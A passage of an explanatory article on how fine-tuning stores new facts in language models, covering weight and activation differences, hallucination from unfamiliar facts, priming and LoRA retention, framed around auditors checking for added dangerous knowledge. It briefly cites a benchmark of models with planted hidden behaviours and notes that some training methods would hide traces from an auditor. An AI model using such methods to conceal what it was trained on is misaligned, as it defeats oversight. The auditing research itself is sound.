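# How fine-tuning stores newly learned facts and whether they leave localizable traces

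## What counts as a localizable trace of a learned fact

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and is a common way to give a model facts it lacked, such as the name of a new pope, a company's price list, or a laboratory method that the original developers deliberately kept out of the training data. Anyone who has both the base model (the model before fine-tuning) and the fine-tuned version can subtract the weights of one from those of the other. It is an open question in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, whether the new facts can be located and read in that difference. The question matters in practice to anyone who has to judge whether a modified model now contains dangerous knowledge.

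An auditor in that position often cannot inspect the training data because, as Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuning datasets are frequently undisclosed or too large to work through. They define the auditor's problem as a task with three inputs: a model M, a fine-tuned version M′, and a question in ordinary language about how the two differ, such as "What topic have you been trained on?" The output is an answer in ordinary language. Researchers can easily test a comparison method on this task by choosing the answer first, training M′ to match it, and checking whether the method recovers it. Much of the research on traces of learned facts works this way, with planted facts whose wording the researchers know in advance.

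### How a transformer arrives at a fact

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to the vector and leaves the rest in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that the earlier layers have added. For one token position, the vector after layer l is

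h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) comes from attention and m(l) from the feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions: it copies material from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix to get a wider vector (typically four times as wide), applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, associate attention mainly with routing information and feed-forward layers with transforming it and retrieving facts, though this is a tendency and no more. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. That score is the logit. A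 standard function, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. A common example, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), is the Space Needle, its location, and Seattle. To test for the fact, researchers give the model a prompt that contains the subject and relation, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and check whether it assigns "Seattle" a high probability. On this account, learning a new fact means raising the logit of the right object wherever the text joins that subject to that relation, preferably under any wording, without changing other predictions. Triples work well for facts about landmarks and film casts but much less well for procedures with many steps, and some of the knowledge that worries people about dangerous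 models is procedural.

### Two subtractions

The weight difference is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, or ΔW = W_ft − W_base for a single matrix. The activation difference is the same subtraction applied to the vectors that pass through each model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) defines it as the fine-tuned model's residual stream minus the base model's, for the same text, layer and token position. Two models have one weight difference, but their activation difference depends on the text they are run on.

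A line of algebra connects the two. Suppose that a matrix receives the input x in the base model and x′ in the fine-tuned one. Its outputs then differ by

W_ft x′ − W_base x = ΔW x + W_ft (x′ − x).

The term ΔW x comes from the change to this matrix. The remaining term comes from changes earlier in the network, which alter the matrix's input. A large activation difference at layer 20 therefore doesn't prove that the weights of layer 20 changed.

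Both subtractions also depend on having the right base model, which may not be the main release. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared a released fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with the main release of its supposed base. The two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00 across all 112 matrices, meaning that they were unrelated. A checkpoint on a separate branch, from late in the base model's training, matched at 0.995. The difference between the unrelated models still resembled a normal fine-tuning update on a standard measure of its shape, so that measure would not have revealed the mismatch.

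### Low-rank, sparse and distributed changes

The hope behind much auditing is that a few new facts will leave a small change. "Small" can mean several things here, and a common training method makes them easy to confuse. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original matrix W₀ and train only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA, so that ΔW = BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r caps the number of independent directions in the correction BA. In practice, a fixed scaling factor also multiplies BA. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is about 0.8% as many. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ and discard B and A. The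 result looks like any other model file, and the correction's low rank is visible only after subtracting the base weights.

A low-rank update generally changes every weight in the matrix, so that 0.8% is not the share of weights that changed. In the smallest case, a rank of one, suppose B has the single column u = (1, 2) and A has the single row v = (3, 1). Their product BA is a matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and all four entries are non-zero. But the output it adds is always a multiple of (1, 2). The input (1, 0) adds (3, 6), the input (0, 1) adds (1, 2), and the input (1, −3) adds nothing because it is perpendicular to v. A low-rank change can therefore alter every weight in the matrix and still affect the output for only some inputs.

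A sparse change leaves most of a matrix's entries unchanged, but it need not have low rank. Adding 5 to each diagonal entry of the 4096 by 4096 matrix alters 4,096 entries, about 0.02% of the total, and that change has the full rank of 4096. Real training can also produce sparse changes of nearly full rank. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards or preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, but in the models whose rank they measured, the updates had over 99% of the maximum rank. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict chosen texts, left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged. That result is more relevant here because supervised training is the usual way to teach facts.

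Some of the sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues measured may come from rounding. All the checkpoints they compared were in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that rounds away very small changes to the weights. In a first round of Altaf's own training runs, which also used bfloat16, 77–98% of the weights never changed because of rounding. When the weights were stored in 32 bits, about one in 100,000 remained unchanged.

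In Altaf's measurements, full fine-tuning produces an update with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. In one small model, the strongest direction in a typical weight matrix held 4.2% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries), compared with 0.6% in a random matrix, but the tail still held most of the energy. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) similarly treats updates as a low-rank signal plus random noise. Strong directions alone don't show that a model has learned facts. Among Altaf's runs, the most concentrated update came from training on Wikipedia articles with their words in scrambled order, which contained no facts to learn. None of the runs taught a short list of new facts, so they show the shape of the update but not what it stores.

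*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which each new fact changes a weight matrix by an outer product like the one above, with one vector for the answer and another for the subject. Rank-one edits, which aim to replace one fact by direct calculation, have the same form by design. In this model, an auditor looking for a single fact would be looking for one direction. When several facts are added to the same matrix, however, the auditor can't separate them without further information, because a matrix of rank two or more splits into outer products in infinitely many ways. The paper also extends its model to distributed storage, where several attention and feed-forward components each hold part of the association and take their input at different depths.

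A weight difference can also be low-rank because of how the experiment was set up. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models with planted facts, all trained with LoRA. Goel and colleagues trained most of their models at rank 1 or rank 8. In such models the change is low-rank because the experimenters chose the rank before training, so the low rank is not evidence about how the weights store facts.

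### Four places to look

The obvious place to look for a trace is the weights. An auditor can compare the model files from before and after fine-tuning without needing any text. But the comparison yields millions of small, unlabelled numbers, and individual entries are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that connects to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The stream's coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning, so a single changed entry in a matrix that writes to the stream has none either.

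A second place to look for a trace is in the components and token positions that use the changed weights, since training may alter a matrix that plays no part in producing the new fact. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) tests this by running the base model on a prompt and swapping in fine-tuned matrices only at chosen layers and tokens, for instance only while the model processes the subject's name. The swapped matrices are sufficient at those positions if the model gives the right answer, and necessary if the answer disappears when everything except them comes from the fine-tuned model. The older technique of replacing activations overwrites whatever information had already reached that point, which makes it hard to tell a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes it along.

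An auditor can also look for a trace in the activations by running both models on the same text and subtracting. The text need not concern the planted subject. Minder and colleagues average the difference at the middle layer over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated passages. Any difference they find is a side effect of the training and does not necessarily show where the model stores anything.

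The last kind of trace is in the output probabilities, which can be measured without access to the model's internals. *Diff Mining* (2026) takes a token's logit in the fine-tuned model and subtracts its logit in the base model, given the same context. A positive difference means that fine-tuning raised the token's score. Brzozowski and colleagues do something similar with log-probabilities. A trace in the outputs may reveal a fact explicitly without showing which weights produced it.

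A positive finding in any of these places is easy to overinterpret. Barez and colleagues warn that transformers often represent the same information redundantly, so a component with a strong causal effect may be a small part of the mechanism. They also describe false positives in model diffing, which compares two models to find what training changed. A feature that looks new in the fine-tuned model may be an old one that has rotated to a different direction.

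### Three grades of reading

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on false film credits, such as Keanu Reeves starring in *The Departed* with Meryl Streep, an example from experiments by Nief and colleagues. An auditor might establish only that the weights changed, and by how much. A better method might show that the training concerned films and actors. A full result would recover the credit itself, with both actors linked to the film. A list containing "Reeves", "Streep" and "Departed" would not be enough, because the fact is how those names are related.

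Papers in this area can use "recover" for either of the two higher grades, which differ widely. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of subject areas in a model's fine-tuning data, using the base and final weights plus labelled samples from the likely source of the data. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) identifies the domain of the training data from the fine-tuned model alone. Both results concern topics. Knowing that a model has had extra training in virology could be quite useful to a regulator, but it would not show whether the training text was a teaching aid or a weapon manual. Brzozowski and colleagues distinguish topic from specific content in their marking scheme, which runs from 1 to 5. Vocabulary from the right domain earns at most a 2, while a 4 requires two to four specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the planted text, and a 5 requires at least five.

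The grade a method reaches also depends on how the model learned its new content. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that the ones trained on synthetic documents, machine-written texts that treat the planted material as true, were easier to audit than the ones trained on demonstrations. The study tested behaviours rather than facts, but a method that does well on test models may still do worse on a model trained differently.

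A model also cannot always use a fact that can be read out of it. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) tracks pairs of facts during fine-tuning to find when the model can combine them in a reasoning step. When the model had memorized both facts, the information was already present at certain layers, and manually routing it into certain other layers produced the right answer, but without this intervention the model failed. With more training, the information spread to more layers, and in the successful cases the model began to reason with it unaided. However, once a model can recite a fact, the training error is close to zero and drives little further change, so the fact can remain in the weights without being usable in the model's reasoning.

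## Training on unfamiliar facts: slow learning and more wrong answers

Fine-tuning data often contains facts that the base model never learned. Many researchers suspected that training a model to state things it has no basis for might teach it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a controlled experiment on which most later work builds. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned the unfamiliar ones, it began to fail questions that it had previously answered correctly. An auditor who cannot see the training data might hope to use those failures as evidence that someone has added facts.

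### Sorting facts by what the model can already answer

The experiment used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and EntityQuestions, a collection of questions such as "Where is Paris located?" built from subject–relation–object triples. The training questions covered 12 relations, including birthplace, spouse and record label. Another 7 relations appeared only in test questions. No subject or object appeared in both the training and test sets, so the model had to answer test questions from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

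Gekhman and colleagues first had to determine which facts were new to the model. For each question, they made ten prompts, each opening with four randomly chosen solved examples of the same relation. For each prompt, they collected one answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and 16 more by random sampling, which sometimes takes a less probable one. They used the resulting 170 answers to sort each fact into one of four categories.

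| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answers are always right | Founder of Science of Mind: Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answers are sometimes right | Capital of Toledo District: Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answers are never right, but sampled ones sometimes are | Occupation of Scott McGrew: journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Location of Benedict: Hubbard County | 36% |

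The Unknown label was fairly accurate. After fine-tuning on other facts, no model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. An answer had to match the expected words exactly to be marked correct, but when Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers marked wrong, 90 really were wrong.

### Slow uptake, then wrong answers

Every training set in the main experiment contained 6,142 examples, and only the proportion of Unknown facts differed. Training ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model answered every training question correctly. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after only 5 to 10 epochs. Stopping training at that peak is a standard precaution called early stopping.

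At the early-stopping point, the model answered most of the known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions then declined as it learned the rest. Because the training set had a fixed size, more Unknown examples also meant fewer known ones, which might have explained the decline. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed the Unknown examples and trained again on what remained. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained without the Unknown examples were clearly more accurate, which indicates that the Unknown examples were themselves harmful, but mostly once the model had learned them.

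A straight line fitted to the results of all these runs summarizes the pattern:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of Known examples the model has fitted, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same quantity for Unknown examples. When half the dataset is Unknown, neither can exceed 0.5. Suppose that early in training the model has fitted 90% of the Known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones. Then K = 0.45 and U = 0.05, and the line gives 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. Once the model has fitted everything, K = U = 0.5 and the line gives 36.4%. The measured accuracies for this dataset were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both predictions are too low, but the predicted fall of 3.4 points roughly matches the measured fall of 4.2.

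For the 7 relations absent from training, the coefficients had the same signs but were less than half as large (3.2 and −3.0). Learning where obscure places are located therefore made the model somewhat worse at naming company founders.

The damage was most visible in a run that used only Unknown facts. Between early stopping and epoch 50, accuracy on the full test set fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Long training alone does not explain this, because the full-test accuracy of a model trained only on HighlyKnown facts barely changed over the same period, from 40.5% to 40.0%.

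Gekhman and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, counting any failure on a question that the base model could answer, whether fine-tuning erased the fact or only stopped the model from producing it. Early stopping avoids most of the harm by leaving most of the new facts unlearned, so it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn them. If the model doesn't need to learn them, the developer can instead replace the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the dataset was Unknown, this kept accuracy on the questions that the model answered at 61.8% throughout training, although the model answered fewer than 60% of all the questions.

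### The same effect in newer models

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, but the effect has since appeared in several open models. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeated the design on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training data contained only known facts.

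Real fine-tuning data consists mostly of longer answers that mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split such answers into single claims, questioned the base version of Qwen 3 4B about each one, and rewrote the answers so that all, half or none of their factual claims were known to the base model. They then fine-tuned a model on each version and asked for 500 biographies. In the biographies the models wrote, 51.8% of claims were supported for the all-known model, 39.5% for the half-known model and 39.1% for the all-unknown model. Nearly all the drop occurred between the all-known and half-known models, so support did not fall in proportion to the share of unknown claims. The all-known model also refused 214 of the requests, compared with 13 and 4 for the others, even though all three had the same number of refusals in their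 training data, so some of its advantage came from declining difficult questions.

Early stopping may offer little protection when a whole category of fact is new. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of them and then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the birth-year questions in fine-tuning were about unfamiliar people, accuracy on the birth years of familiar people was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% when the fine-tuning questions were about familiar people. Accuracy on the other attributes fell much less.

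Across the four attributes, models lost about half their accuracy on the affected attribute after one epoch. The loss was about 81% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B, so larger models were not safer. When the training data kept some familiar examples of the same attribute, accuracy declined gradually until the unfamiliar examples dominated. Someone teaching a model a subject that its developers had withheld would probably be closer to the case where all the examples are unfamiliar.

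### Why old answers go wrong

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model picks up a habit of answering without knowledge. The harm to unrelated relations fits that explanation, and so do the refusals that Becker and colleagues counted. But the harm from a general habit shouldn't depend on how the subjects of the new facts are named, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports that it does. In its experiments, models learned the countries of invented places, which had either names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned all the new facts in both cases, but a million facts with name-like subjects reduced accuracy on held-out places by 39 points, while a million with random identifiers reduced it by at most 4. This difference is also hard to explain by a shortage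 of storage space.

The outer-product model of storage from the same paper offers an explanation. To a first approximation, a single training step on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the logit of "Greece" for Milan by

η × ⟨u_Greece, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

where η is the learning rate, u_Greece is the output vector for Greece, ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the k vectors represent the places. Angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The more the base model's vector for Bergadena resembles its vector for Milan, the more the new fact pushes Milan towards Greece. If enough such pushes accumulate, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". With 10,000 new facts and four grades of resemblance to real city names, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, in the order that the formula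 predicts. The formula is too idealized to predict the amounts.

If new facts interfere with old ones, both must rely on some of the same parts of the model. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for these parts in a small transformer trained from scratch on the biographies of 64,000 invented people. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. The attention patterns hardly changed. A toy network with a single hidden layer and no attention reproduced the main effects, which led Zucchet and colleagues to attribute them to changes in the feed-forward layers.

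*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports a similar result from freezing parts of a larger model, Qwen 2.5. When only the attention weights were updated, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. When only the feed-forward weights were updated, it learned 94% of the new facts, but accuracy on the old ones fell to 78%, the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. This shows that feed-forward weights are sufficient for storing new facts when nothing else can change, but not which of those weights matter or where the facts are stored when all the weights can change.

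Dang and colleagues reach a different conclusion about attention. In their models, training on unfamiliar facts reduced attention to the person's name, and the models with the largest reductions also made the most errors. A training penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs near their original values reduced errors on the affected attribute. The two findings may be compatible, because changes in earlier feed-forward layers can disturb attention by altering its input, and a penalty on attention outputs also limits those changes.

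Dang and colleagues also found that much of the damage is reversible. They trained a model on unfamiliar facts, then on familiar ones, which made up the last 20% of the training data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts, even though the test facts appeared in neither part. The model could not have relearned the test facts from the familiar data, so they must have remained in its weights even when it failed to produce them.

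### New answers in unrelated contexts

The Milan example predicts a particular kind of error, in which a model answers an old question with the answer to a new one. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured this directly and called it priming. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, generate 1,320 short texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords, and trained models on one text at a time. One text ended with the claim that joy is most often associated with the color vermilion. After learning it, the model also suggested vermilion as a color for sand, polluted water and human skin.

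The priming score divides the keyword's probability after training by its probability before training, averaged over a set of prompts on the same theme. If the probability of "vermilion" as the color of sand rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, that prompt would contribute a ratio of 100. The best predictor of the score was how surprising the keyword had been in its original text. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 under the base model leaked into other prompts, while more probable ones leaked very little. Leakage was much weaker across themes, for example when the prompts asked about jobs instead of colors.

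Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart, were enough to produce this pattern. Learning was slow in Gekhman's experiment, but that experiment measured exact answers to thousands of questions, which are much harder to produce than a rise in one word's probability. Leakage might therefore appear before a model can reliably state the fact, although neither study measured both on the same facts.

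Sun and colleagues also tried discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes and keeping the rest. Priming in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96%, while the model still completed the original text with the right keyword. Gemma and Llama models behaved similarly. This counts against looking for a new fact in the weights that changed most, because in these models the largest changes accounted for most of the priming and were not needed for the memorized text. Sun and colleagues could not explain why.

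### Recognition comes before recall

The experiments on slow learning test recall, where the model has to produce the answer itself. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared recall with recognition, the ability to judge whether a stated fact is true. They taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training data contained ten paraphrases of each fact and no questions.

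In every model, recognition developed before recall. For part of the training, models could tell true statements from corrupted ones well above chance but produced almost none of the answers. The training loss fell during this period and showed no sign of this gap. Recognition also survived later training on unrelated facts better than recall did. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact's answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer to an open question but accepted both the old and new answers as true.

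A model that fails an open question may therefore have learned more than its answer suggests. True-or-false questions would be a more sensitive test for added facts. They might detect some of the Unknown facts that Gekhman's model had not fitted at early stopping, though nobody has tried this. But the auditor would have to write the statement first, so the method can only confirm facts the auditor already suspects.

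### Using the side effects in an audit

An auditor who has no specific fact to test for could still give the base and fine-tuned models the same general-knowledge quiz and compare their errors. A large rise in errors would be some evidence of training on unfamiliar material, but other kinds of training cause it too. In Gekhman's experiment, a model fine-tuned on WeaklyKnown facts, which the base model could already sometimes produce, scored 95.0% on HighlyKnown facts at early stopping but only 73.5% after 50 epochs.

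The absence of new errors would prove even less. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, self-distillation, which penalizes the model when its output probabilities drift from those of a frozen earlier copy, cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from 15 points to about 2. The model still learned almost as many new facts as in ordinary fine-tuning. Ending training with a batch of familiar facts, as Dang and colleagues did, would also hide much of the damage. A developer might use either method just to get a better model, not to deceive anyone.

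The topic of a model's errors is weak evidence of what its training data was about. A model that became worse mainly at questions about university degrees may have been trained on facts about degrees, but Dang and colleagues found that errors spread according to shared wording more than shared meaning. Reasoning questions that resembled the training questions in wording but differed in meaning lost 16.6% of their accuracy, while questions with the same meaning in different words lost 6.7%. The errors also concern old facts, and each one reflects the combined effect of many new facts. Very different sets of new facts could therefore produce the same errors.

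Leakage is more informative to an auditor because the leaked word comes from the new text itself. Sun and colleagues knew their keywords in advance, but an auditor would have to search the whole vocabulary for words that have become more probable. That search might miss an unsurprising answer. Even a clear result would identify only the object of the fact, not its subject or relation. A model that keeps proposing "vermilion" has probably learned something about vermilion, but the 110 texts built around that word make different claims, and the leaked word alone does not show which of them the model learned.

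## Twenty facts written one after another: adapters, forgetting and what remains

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are small trained corrections to a model's frozen weights. They are a popular fine-tuning method that uses few computing resources, but they have a reputation for retaining new knowledge poorly. If that reputation is accurate, facts taught through an adapter might fade at the next update and leave little for an auditor to find.

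The reputation comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics and measured learning by the model's scores on tests of those skills. It did not test whether models keep newly taught facts. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the best adapter (rank 256) solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. After training on about 100,000 programming questions and answers, a rank-16 adapter reached 35.8%, while a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning at about 50%.

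"Forgetting" in that study meant losing abilities the base model already had, such as commonsense reasoning and answering school science questions. Training with adapters usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. After the Python training, the average score on these older abilities was 61.7% with the rank-256 adapter and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, the two scores were nearly equal.

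### How much an adapter can hold

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the answers to up to 3,000 factual questions that it had never got right, using rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward layers only. The model learned 500 facts almost perfectly and 98% of the 3,000. When the training data also included ten facts it already knew for each new one, it learned only 48% of the 3,000 in the same ten passes through the data, apparently because it learned more slowly, not because the adapter was full. The test reused the training questions, so these scores measure memorization.

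Training on even a few facts had side effects. The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, but most of the fine-tuned models almost never declined. After training on ten new facts and nothing else, one model gave fewer than half as many different answers as before, and it answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity in bits, which makes it independent of any particular set of facts. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence x carries 704. Knowing a language does not help to predict random tokens, so any improvement over chance must come from memorizing that sequence. If the trained model gives the sequence probability p(x), the number of memorized bits is

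m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x)).

A model that gives a 704-bit sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has memorized 604 of those bits. In a small test model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. An adapter with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when placed on the feed-forward layers and 2.03 when placed on the attention layers. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), which used ordinary instruction data, also found attention-only adapters weaker at equal size. Adapters that included the feed-forward layers matched full fine-tuning until the dataset exceeded their capacity, provided that their learning rate was about ten times higher.

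These capacities are large compared with what a list of facts needs. A rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.15 million parameters and stored about 2 bits in each, or 2.3 million bits. Specifying one of a million equally likely answers takes about 20 bits. By this rough measure, the adapter has room for over 100,000 such answers, though linking each answer to its subject would use some of that space.

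The training data affects how much of an adapter's capacity a model uses. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on recent scientific papers and graded the models' answers to questions about them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.2 after training on the papers' original text, 5.9 after training on questions and answers generated from them, and 6.8 after training on a mix of original text, questions, summaries and rewrites. They also taught models an invented phone book and found that higher ranks held more entries but used their parameters less efficiently. Tan and colleagues found that higher ranks used their parameters more efficiently. The results probably differ because Back's largest set of facts had only 20,000 tokens, far too few to fill the biggest adapters.

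### One fact at a time

All these adapters learned their facts together. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) instead taught facts one after another, so each new fact went into weights that the previous ones had already changed. They used invented facts, most of which contradict common knowledge, and Qwen3 models, mainly the 4-billion-parameter version. In the main experiment, they trained a separate rank-16 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices for each of twenty facts, merging each adapter into the model before training the next.

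After twenty merges, the weight difference for any one matrix is

ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B₂₀A₂₀

and its rank can be as high as 320. An auditor who has only the first and last models sees just this sum.

O'Neill and colleagues compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement of the fact in two fixed formats. The other contained 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in some situation, and contrasts with the ordinary rule that the fact breaks.

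One of the facts was "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." The test included simple questions, such as what happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C, and questions that require the model to use the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict scoring, the model has to say that the cold would melt the vessel. Lenient scoring also accepts a statement that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, without an answer about the vessel. A large gap between the two scores means that the model can repeat the fact but often fails to apply it.

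Immediately after learning a fact from repeated statements, models scored 26–28 percentage points higher under lenient scoring than strict scoring. With varied examples, the gap was 3–4 points. The pattern held for adapters in both the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models and for full fine-tuning in the smaller one. More repetition did not narrow the gap, but 24 varied prompts that asked the model only to recall or rephrase the fact, not to apply it, cut it from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

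Models trained on varied examples still used the facts less reliably than the original model did with the facts in its prompt. O'Neill and colleagues wrote questions that could be answered only by combining two of the invented facts. Models trained on varied examples of both facts got 32% right, compared with 91% for the original model with both facts in its prompt. When asked simply to state a fact they had learned, the trained models produced the right content only 34% of the time.

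The difference between the two kinds of data became much larger over the full sequence. After the twentieth fact, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen under strict scoring, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. The models with the low score had still learned from the repeated statements, since they answered 65% of the questions correctly before any later training.

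### Later training data decides what survives

In the main experiment, a model that learned early facts from repeated statements also learned the later ones that way. The 1% could therefore be because repeated statements store a fact weakly or because they damage facts already stored. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact with either kind of data, then ten more with either kind. They repeated this for 24 original facts, with three runs each, and scored only questions the models had answered correctly just after learning the original fact.

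| Data for the original fact | Retention after ten repeated-statement facts | Retention after ten varied-example facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Averaged over the rows, varied data for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Varied data for the original fact changed retention by −2.4 points (−9.2 to 4.1). Whether a fact was retained therefore depended mostly on the training that followed it.

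Part of the 37.6 points reflects general damage, because the repeated statements also made models much worse at using facts in the prompt. Even when the prompt included the original fact, these models scored 45.5 points lower than the models whose later facts came with varied examples. Some produced repetitive text, but excluding the affected questions reduced the effect only to 36.8 points.

In the main experiment, when models trained on repeated statements had completely forgotten a fact, 69% of their wrong answers about it contained material from a fact they learned later. Training on repeated statements seems to make a model recite recent training text in response to almost any question. Sun and colleagues measured a similar leakage of new words into unrelated prompts. An auditor who used leaked words as clues might find mostly the most recently learned facts.

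Another possible explanation is that successive adapters overwrite one another because they respond to the same input directions. O'Neill and colleagues tested this explanation with O-LoRA, a method that penalizes a new adapter for sharing input directions with earlier ones. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Strict accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a small difference for an experiment with only three runs. The adapters hardly overlapped even without the penalty, so it had little to reduce. The comparison covered only two of the attention matrices in each layer, so changes to the feed-forward layers could still interfere with one another.

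Retention also depended on the training method. In distillation, a model learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. With the same varied prompts, models distilled on the copy's answers retained 13%, and models distilled on their own answers retained 27–31%. Both did worse than models trained in the ordinary way on varied examples.

### What remains of a forgotten fact

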